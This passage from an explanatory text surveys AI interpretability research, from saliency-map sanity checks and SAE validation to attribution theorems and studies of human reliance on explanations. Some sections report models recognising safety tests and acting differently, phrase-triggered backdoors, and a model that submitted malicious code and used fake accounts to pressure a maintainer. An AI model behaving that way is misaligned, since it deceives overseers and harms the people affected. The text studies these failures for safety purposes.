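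Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. They argue that if so short an explanation could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Rudin makes a similar point about explanations that match an opaque model perfectly, but she concludes that people should look for a readable model. Hendrycks and Hiscott think a model needs much of its complexity to handle unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, so a summary that keeps only the main patterns leaves out the cases where the model is most likely to be dangerous.

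Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to study models the way meteorologists study the weather. Meteorologists predict rain from larger patterns, such as areas of low pressure, rather than by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. In 2021, for example, researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability over the previous decade as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on the mechanistic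 kind.

The argument from size is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but developers often need much less. To find out why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Anthropic's researchers needed only the small part of the explanation that concerned language, and it led them to faulty training examples. Their investigation came after Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, and it makes "roughly nonexistent" harder to defend today.

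Hendrycks and Hiscott do not want to rely on tests alone either. They favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, much like the probes and steering vectors described earlier. Their essay supports the testing camp's doubts about detailed explanations, but they still want developers to work on a model's internals.

### One safeguard among several

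Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for very powerful AI, because a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its internal processes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he rejects this argument because it relies on a lower standard for interpretability than for testing.

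Interpretability tools make errors too, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check them against. Proving that something is absent is also very difficult. Researchers who find no signs of deception in a network may have missed them, and Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the network to be sure. He doesn't expect either approach to be "highly reliable", which he defines as something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. When a reader mentioned a probe that detected deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

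He still wants developers to use interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. The benefit of adding a layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{tests miss})\times P(\text{internal tool misses}\mid\text{tests miss})$$

Suppose the tests and an internal tool each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the tool misses exactly the models that the tests miss, it adds nothing, and one in ten still gets through. Nanda hopes for something close to the first case, since a tool that reads activations should fail for different reasons from a test that reads answers. Nobody has measured how far this holds for real deceptive models. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he likes because they are simple and they work.

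Interpretability is probably not his first choice, however. For the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, he expects quicker gains from black-box methods, such as monitoring the chain of thought, or asking many copies of a model the same question when the copies cannot coordinate with each other and looking for inconsistencies.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought is partly like a test result, because developers can read it without access to the model's activations, and partly like an explanation, because it may describe why the model acts as it does. Nanda accepts that it can misrepresent the model's reasoning. He expects it to be more informative on tasks at the limit of the model's ability, because the model probably has to write down intermediate steps to solve them, as most people need paper for long division.

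MGH CLAI's *The AI Black Box*, a discussion of medical AI, uses the term "necessity-based transparency" for cases where a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard task. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it learned to do so in training, and this habit is much less stable. A developer therefore has more reason to rely on the written reasoning behind a long, difficult plan than on a few sentences written with an easy diagnosis.

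According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind each report that their newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier versions. The UK AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful.

### The cases nobody tried

Defenders of interpretability reply that tests cover only the cases someone tried. Basic statistics shows how much this matters for rare failures. Suppose a model fails in a proportion $p$ of cases. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible:

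$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail about once in every 1,000 tasks. That rate might be excellent for a model that reads X-rays, but an agent that carries out a million tasks daily could fail 1,000 times a day. If one of those failures might be catastrophic, a developer would need millions of tests to rule it out.

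Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use. A random sample will almost never reveal a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase.

### Models that suspect a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Aspirin works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a language model can often recognise a test and may act differently because of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of American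 ones within a few months.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to distinguish suspicion from its effect on behaviour, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's audits. In 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the investigator found internal evidence connecting awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

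In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the score substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models do badly partly because they misjudge what a test is about.

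This gives supporters of testing a partial answer, since OpenAI found the gap by comparing models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in use. Developers can measure the gap and correct for it in common situations, but not before a model is in use, or for a dangerous situation that has not yet come up outside a test.

The UK institute's cybersecurity incident shows how hard behaviour can be to interpret. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Newer models behaved better when the institute and Anthropic tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either could produce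 good behaviour in a test, so good behaviour alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Evidence from inside a model could help decide between them, as it did in the audit of Opus 4.6 by revealing signs of unspoken test awareness. But this evidence is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

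Lee and colleagues want developers to use interpretability as a form of evaluation, but they agree that its claims must first be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Suppose that every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data, so the researchers have to test the model on sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs to find out which is true.

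## Do explanations describe what the model really does?

When Ribeiro's team checked LIME on simple models, they knew which features those models used and could count how many LIME found. Nobody has such a list for an opaque model, and a plausible explanation may still be false. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, mostly in four ways:

- They randomise the model, replacing what it has learned with random numbers, and explain it again. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on what the model had learned.
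- They remove the features that the explanation cites and see whether the output changes as much as it should.
- They intervene on the model's internals, changing the activations that the explanation names, and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.
- They plant a known cause in a model or a dataset and see whether the method finds it.

Failing one of these tests is usually more informative than passing, because an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly.

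### Convincing explanations of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it got more than 95 per cent of those labels right. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess about new ones. A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

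Maps from plain gradients changed when the model's parameters were randomized. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers to mark the regions that support a class. But guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every parameter was random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. A developer who used them for debugging would have seen much the same map whether or not the classifier worked.

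Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In its results, the outline of the bird survived a good deal of randomisation, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, became scrambled almost immediately. Anyone who looked only at the outline would have missed this change.

Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. This time guided backpropagation passed, highlighting the relevant object in the trained networks and giving visibly different maps for a random network. The original result is still a good reason not to judge saliency maps by eye, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is useless for every task.

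*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to probes, SAEs and causal analyses. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives.

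The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is a copy of the language model BERT with random parameters. A probe trained on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of numbers, so the probe itself can learn which words occur in bad reviews.

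The paper therefore proposes comparing the probe with probes on many random networks, instead of with guessing:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

$T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, $T_b$ is the accuracy of a similar probe on random copy $b$, and $B$ is the number of copies. The numerator is one plus the number of copies that do at least as well as the trained network. A small $p$ means that random copies rarely match the trained network.

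With 100 random copies, the sentiment probes failed this test. They easily beat guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but did not do significantly better on any layer than on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In a different model, Pythia-160m, probes for the location of places passed clearly in the last layers, even though the numbers that represented the place names at the start already contained much of the information.

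A probe that fails this test can still be useful. A developer who only wants to flag harmful requests may not need to know where an accurate probe's information comes from. The test matters when someone claims that the model itself computed that information.

### SAE features that the model never learned

SAEs have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. They then scored the SAEs' features with a common method, in which a language model labels a feature and then uses the label to judge whether the highlighted words in new examples activate the feature.

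For the largest model, the labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained original. The gap was wider for small models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control experiment where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, so the network could not detect repeated words.

However, features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The score did not reflect this difference because it measures only how well a label fits. "Responds to the word *bank*" may be a perfect label for a feature that gives no information about what the model learned.

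Researchers have no list of correct labels to check the language model's labels against. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead check whether several independently generated labels agree, and have people inspect the doubtful cases. They acknowledge that the language models may agree because they share biases.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the problem by building artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a dictionary of 3,200. They then trained four leading types of SAE on these activations, giving each the number of features to look for.

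In the more realistic version of the experiment, some planted features were common and others very rare. All four types rebuilt the activations fairly well, recovering about 71 per cent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted features and the best found 43 per cent. Almost all of these were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the best type found 99.9 per cent, but another found only 3 of the 3,200.

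This is discouraging for alignment audits, because a fault that rarely appears may well depend on a rare feature. A good reconstruction score is also poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. However, the experiment assumes that activations are sums of a few separate features, which is itself a hypothesis about language models.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models, whose true features are unknown. They handicapped some SAEs by keeping one part at or near its random starting values. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a test of targeted edits to the model, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Parts kept near their starting values could still learn something, so some of the handicapped SAEs were less random than they sound. But the usual scores hardly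 distinguish a real dictionary of the model's concepts from a largely arbitrary one.

### Removing the features that an explanation cites

The deletion test is a common way to check a saliency map. The researcher removes the map's highest-ranked pixels, a few at a time, and records how quickly the model's score for the class falls. The insertion test adds those pixels to an empty image and records how quickly the score rises. If the map is faithful, the score should change quickly in both tests.

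Each deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, the average colour, or random noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and found that the methods' ranking changed considerably with the choice of replacement.

They proved this happens even in a model that is just a weighted sum. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Replacing the first feature with zero changes the score by 3, and replacing the second changes it by 5, so the second looks more important. But adding the same small amount of noise changes the score three times as much for the first feature. Testing with zeros therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, while testing with noise favours plain gradients.

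Fillings that remove information well also tend to produce pictures unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall because the picture is strange and not because an important feature is missing. The ranking from the insertion test is more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of a method's insertion score accumulates while the picture is still very unnatural. They designed a filling that improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the picture natural, but doesn't eliminate it.

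Another option is to retrain the model without the cited features and measure how much worse it performs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that this doesn't help people without access to the model. Retraining also produces a new model, which may have learned to use other features instead.

### Attributions depend on the reference point

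The choice of filling is one case of a more general problem. SHAP values also depend on a reference, as the loan model with the score $10+20A+10B+30AB$ showed. The applicant with 70 points gets very different credit for her steady income ($A$) and her lack of arrears ($B$) when the bank changes the comparison:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Gap | Credit for steady income | Credit for no arrears |
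|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income, some arrears ($A=0$, $B=0$) | 10 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Steady income, some arrears ($A=1$, $B=0$) | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| No steady income, no arrears ($A=0$, $B=1$) | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, but her steady income gets 35 points, 0 or 50, depending on the row. A feature with a zero in this table can still affect her score. Income gets 0 in the second row, yet her score would drop from 70 to 20 if she lost her steady income.

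The bank could therefore keep almost any of her strengths out of the explanation without lying, just by choosing the reference. Even a reader who knows the reference may not be able to use the numbers to answer the question that matters.

### An impossibility theorem

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the score, and a zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods neither conclusion follows. The theorem covers any method with two properties:

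- It is complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data.
- It is linear, which means that if the model just adds up separate curves, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and their supporters usually count these as strengths.

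The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary within some range around the applicant's value, and that the reference data includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models includes some that behave one way near the applicant and follow a bent line, made of straight pieces, further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

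Now suppose that a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score, and has some rule for deciding this from the attribution alone. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest chance of being right among models where the score rises in a given way, and its specificity the lowest chance among models where it falls in a given way. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

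$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

To see why, suppose a model scores applicants only by income. The average score over the reference applicants is 40, and an applicant who earns €30,000 scores 50. Completeness requires the attribution for her income to be +10, the difference between the two scores, whatever the shape of the curve relating income to score. The score could be rising at €30,000, or it could have peaked at €25,000 and be falling. Changing the curve at incomes far from hers changes the average, so one can give the attribution any value, however the model behaves near her income. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

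The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is usually wrong. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple, such as a plain weighted sum. But Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. In one family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

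Gradients are guaranteed to be correct only about whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the attribution and querying the model directly, by changing the applicant's income to several other values and recording the scores. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, and it works because the user first decides what to ask.

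*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. It suggests scoring groups of features together, much as others have proposed for additive models with many related curves.

### What people do when methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same decision, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Most minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One person had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan according to one method and against refusing it according to another.

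Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed across several types of model. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The gradient and SHAP gave different numbers for the loan applicant because they measure different things, and both were correct. But someone who hasn't decided what to measure can choose the result they like. Developers can also deliberately abuse attributions by building a model that makes harmful decisions but has harmless-looking attributions.

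### Interventions on a network's internals

Researchers who study large models often try to avoid these problems by intervening on the network itself. In the Dallas example, if suppressing the "Texas" feature stops the model from answering "Austin", the feature evidently plays some part in the answer. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with a tiny example that such evidence can still mislead when a network has more than one way of doing the same thing.

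Suppose a network copies a yes-or-no input along two routes, left and right, and answers yes if either route carries a yes. Barez and colleagues define two scores that researchers could use to test an explanation which names some set of components $S$:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{\text{without }S}}{M},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_{\text{only }S}}{M}$$

$M$ measures how strongly the network shows the behaviour. To get the other two values, the researcher replaces the activations of $S$, or of everything except $S$, with neutral ones. In the example, the network still answers correctly without the left route, so the left route has a necessity of 0. It also answers correctly with only the left route, which therefore has a sufficiency of 1. The right route gets the same scores. A researcher who tested only necessity would conclude that the left route does nothing, and one who tested only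 sufficiency would conclude that it does everything.

In a further experiment, the researcher forces the left route to carry a yes when the input is no, and the network wrongly answers yes. An explanation that names only the right route fails to predict this. The reverse experiment rules out the explanation that names only the left route, leaving the one that names both. In a large network, researchers generally don't know in advance which experiment will distinguish the candidate explanations.

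Lee and colleagues find similar weaknesses in much of the causal work on language models. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour. In one case, an SAE feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat data failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

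### Fragile replacement networks

Many claims about circuits and features describe a second network that stands in for the original model. This network, which may be an SAE or a transcoder, imitates one of the model's computing steps with a short list of active features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call both types interpretable replacement networks and test how rewording a sentence affects them.

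One study compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording the input, using five families of small open models. It measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. When a single word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. An overlap of 0.05 means that the lists share about two of their 20 features. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen culture changed to features about workplace culture, so a safety monitor that used only the features would have let the request through.

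Examples like this can't show how bad things might get with other wordings. Ladner and Althoff therefore also proved limits that hold for every activation in a whole region around a sentence. For an SAE, the condition is

$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every }h\text{ in the region}$$

This means that no single number in the rebuilt activation differs from the original by more than $\delta$. Verification software finds a $\delta$ for which it can prove this, and a search for bad cases finds a minimum that $\delta$ can't be below. In GPT-2, both values grew in later layers, so the replacement networks really were less faithful there. Retraining one of GPT-2's SAEs with such proofs in mind reduced the proven $\delta$ by about 90 per cent.

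Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain there when the text was reworded. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is inconsistent. It changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes, and a faithful explanation should reflect that inconsistency. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, because the software can't yet handle a whole language model.

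### Invented details in natural-language descriptions

NLA descriptions also contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text a model had just read, because readers can verify these. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even though the NLAs became better at rebuilding activations.

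The researchers tried to use the reconstructor to sort true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description degraded the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. They also could not use this method to check statements about what the model was planning or suspected, which are the statements an auditor most wants to rely on.

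Barez and colleagues describe a related failure in models trained to answer questions about activations. Such a model may infer the original text and then guess the answer from it. Recent studies found this to be severe and common. The answer may be right, but it reveals nothing the auditor couldn't have learned by reading the conversation. The steering experiments with the rhyming couplet and the rewarded even numbers are better evidence for NLAs because they tested predictions about the model's behaviour.

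### Proposed standards of evidence

Defenders of interpretability accept most of these results and conclude that the field needs stricter tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself takes this view, treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that should come with a margin of error and a comparison with random networks. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. These checks need not take much computation. Twenty random copies are enough for a $p$ below 0.05, and some comparisons require no retraining.

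Lee and colleagues' demand that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive fits well with this. Barez and colleagues turn the five requirements of their framework into measurements. The claim that a "Texas" feature leads a model to answer "Austin" can illustrate them:

| Criterion | What a researcher would check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Does the estimated effect of the feature match the measured effect of suppressing it? |
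| Completeness | For what share of similar questions does the feature account for the answer? |
| Stability | Does the finding survive rewording the question, or training the SAE again from a different random start? |
| Causal validity | Is the feature necessary and sufficient for the answer, and does suppressing it leave unrelated answers alone? |
| Human interpretability | Can people who see the explanation predict the model's answers to new questions better than people who don't? |

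A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, the handicapped SAEs produced features with good labels, which would help with the last criterion, but those features would probably differ from one random start to the next.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to choose the thresholds for success with little theory to guide them. They also acknowledge that checking all five criteria can be too expensive for large studies, especially when it involves human participants. They describe common habits that make published results hard to trust, such as showing only selected examples, leaving out failures, and not comparing a new method with simple alternatives.

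*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not require these tests for exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. For example, an NLA's description led Anthropic's researchers to suspect that some training examples were mistranslated. The description did not have to be reliable, because the researchers could look for such examples, and they found them. An auditor who reports that a model is not hiding anything has no such check, so they need a method that has already passed the tests.

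## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, people follow 64 of its 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
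| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 74 | 88 |
| Model's errors caught | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 76 |

With explanations, people make two more correct decisions but catch only 4 of the model's errors instead of 10. The explanations have mainly made them more likely to agree with the model. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer unread.

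Whether extra agreement pays depends on the model's accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of the model's advice that is right, $\Delta_R$ the rise in the share of right advice that people follow, and $\Delta_W$ the same rise for wrong advice. Then

$$\text{gain}=a\,\Delta_R-(1-a)\,\Delta_W$$

In the example, people follow 90 per cent of the right advice instead of 80, and 80 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 50. Because the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the net gain is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.02, or two more correct decisions in 100. If the model were right only 60 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would lead to six fewer correct decisions in 100. More appropriate reliance would help at any level of accuracy.

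### Experiments from before chatbots

Early studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the model alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped. In one study, people predicting the nutritional content of food were right 46 per cent of the time without the model and 74 per cent with its help, while the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. When the model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy.

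Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of phrases that LIME picked out, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

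On the beer reviews, the workers scored 82 per cent alone and the model scored 84. Together they scored 89 per cent when the workers saw only the model's confidence, and 88 when they also saw LIME's explanation of its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not hold for book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the model's errors there.

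The arguments for the logic questions were written by people. The researchers adapted them from a test preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style. Better writing would not have solved the problem, because good arguments for wrong answers mislead people.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see its real computation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone on almost all the flats. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at anticipating its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than others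 followed the eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, although following it would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model, and in the fourth when a message warned them that the flat was unusual.

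Explanations have not helped doctors much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model's advice, and some with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations drawn on the X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

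| Advice | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations restored about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when given biased advice. The margin of error ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. Even with a recovery of 7.2 points, the clinicians would have done worse than they did without AI.

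The explanations contained clear signs of the bias. They showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The same kind of clue led students to distrust the husky and wolf classifier, but Ribeiro's team had asked those students directly whether they trusted it, whereas the clinicians were busy diagnosing patients.

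Saliency maps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also had a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant.

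Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them on making decisions rather than creating content. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference.

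People and AI together did best when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one group of experiments that used the same interface, people classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, explanations should help most when they make it easier for people to recognise the AI's wrong answers.

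### Making it cheaper to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept wrong advice when checking it isn't worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI might explain its calorie estimate for a meal by listing an estimate for each ingredient. To check the list, a person has to estimate the calories in each ingredient, which is no easier than estimating the whole meal.

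They tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the line instead of searching the maze.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, because solving such a maze unaided takes much longer than following a line. Further experiments, which brought the total to 731 participants, supported this account. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, as a drawn route was compared with a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more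 money for being right.

The idea fits into a simple formula. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking will reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from missing it, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a loan officer receives wrong advice one time in five, can catch half of the errors by checking, and loses €500 for each one she misses. Checking is then worth up to €50 of her time. An explanation can make checking cheaper or more likely to succeed. But a fluent explanation may also convince her that the advice is wrong only one time in 20, and then checking will seem worth only €12.50. The same explanation can make an error easier to find and make her less inclined to look for it.

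The maze explanations were easy to check because every wrong one contained a visible mistake. Few explanations in practice are like this. The loan officer who sees that SHAP attributes 35 points to an applicant's income can compare that number with her general knowledge of lending, but she can't tell from it whether this applicant will repay.

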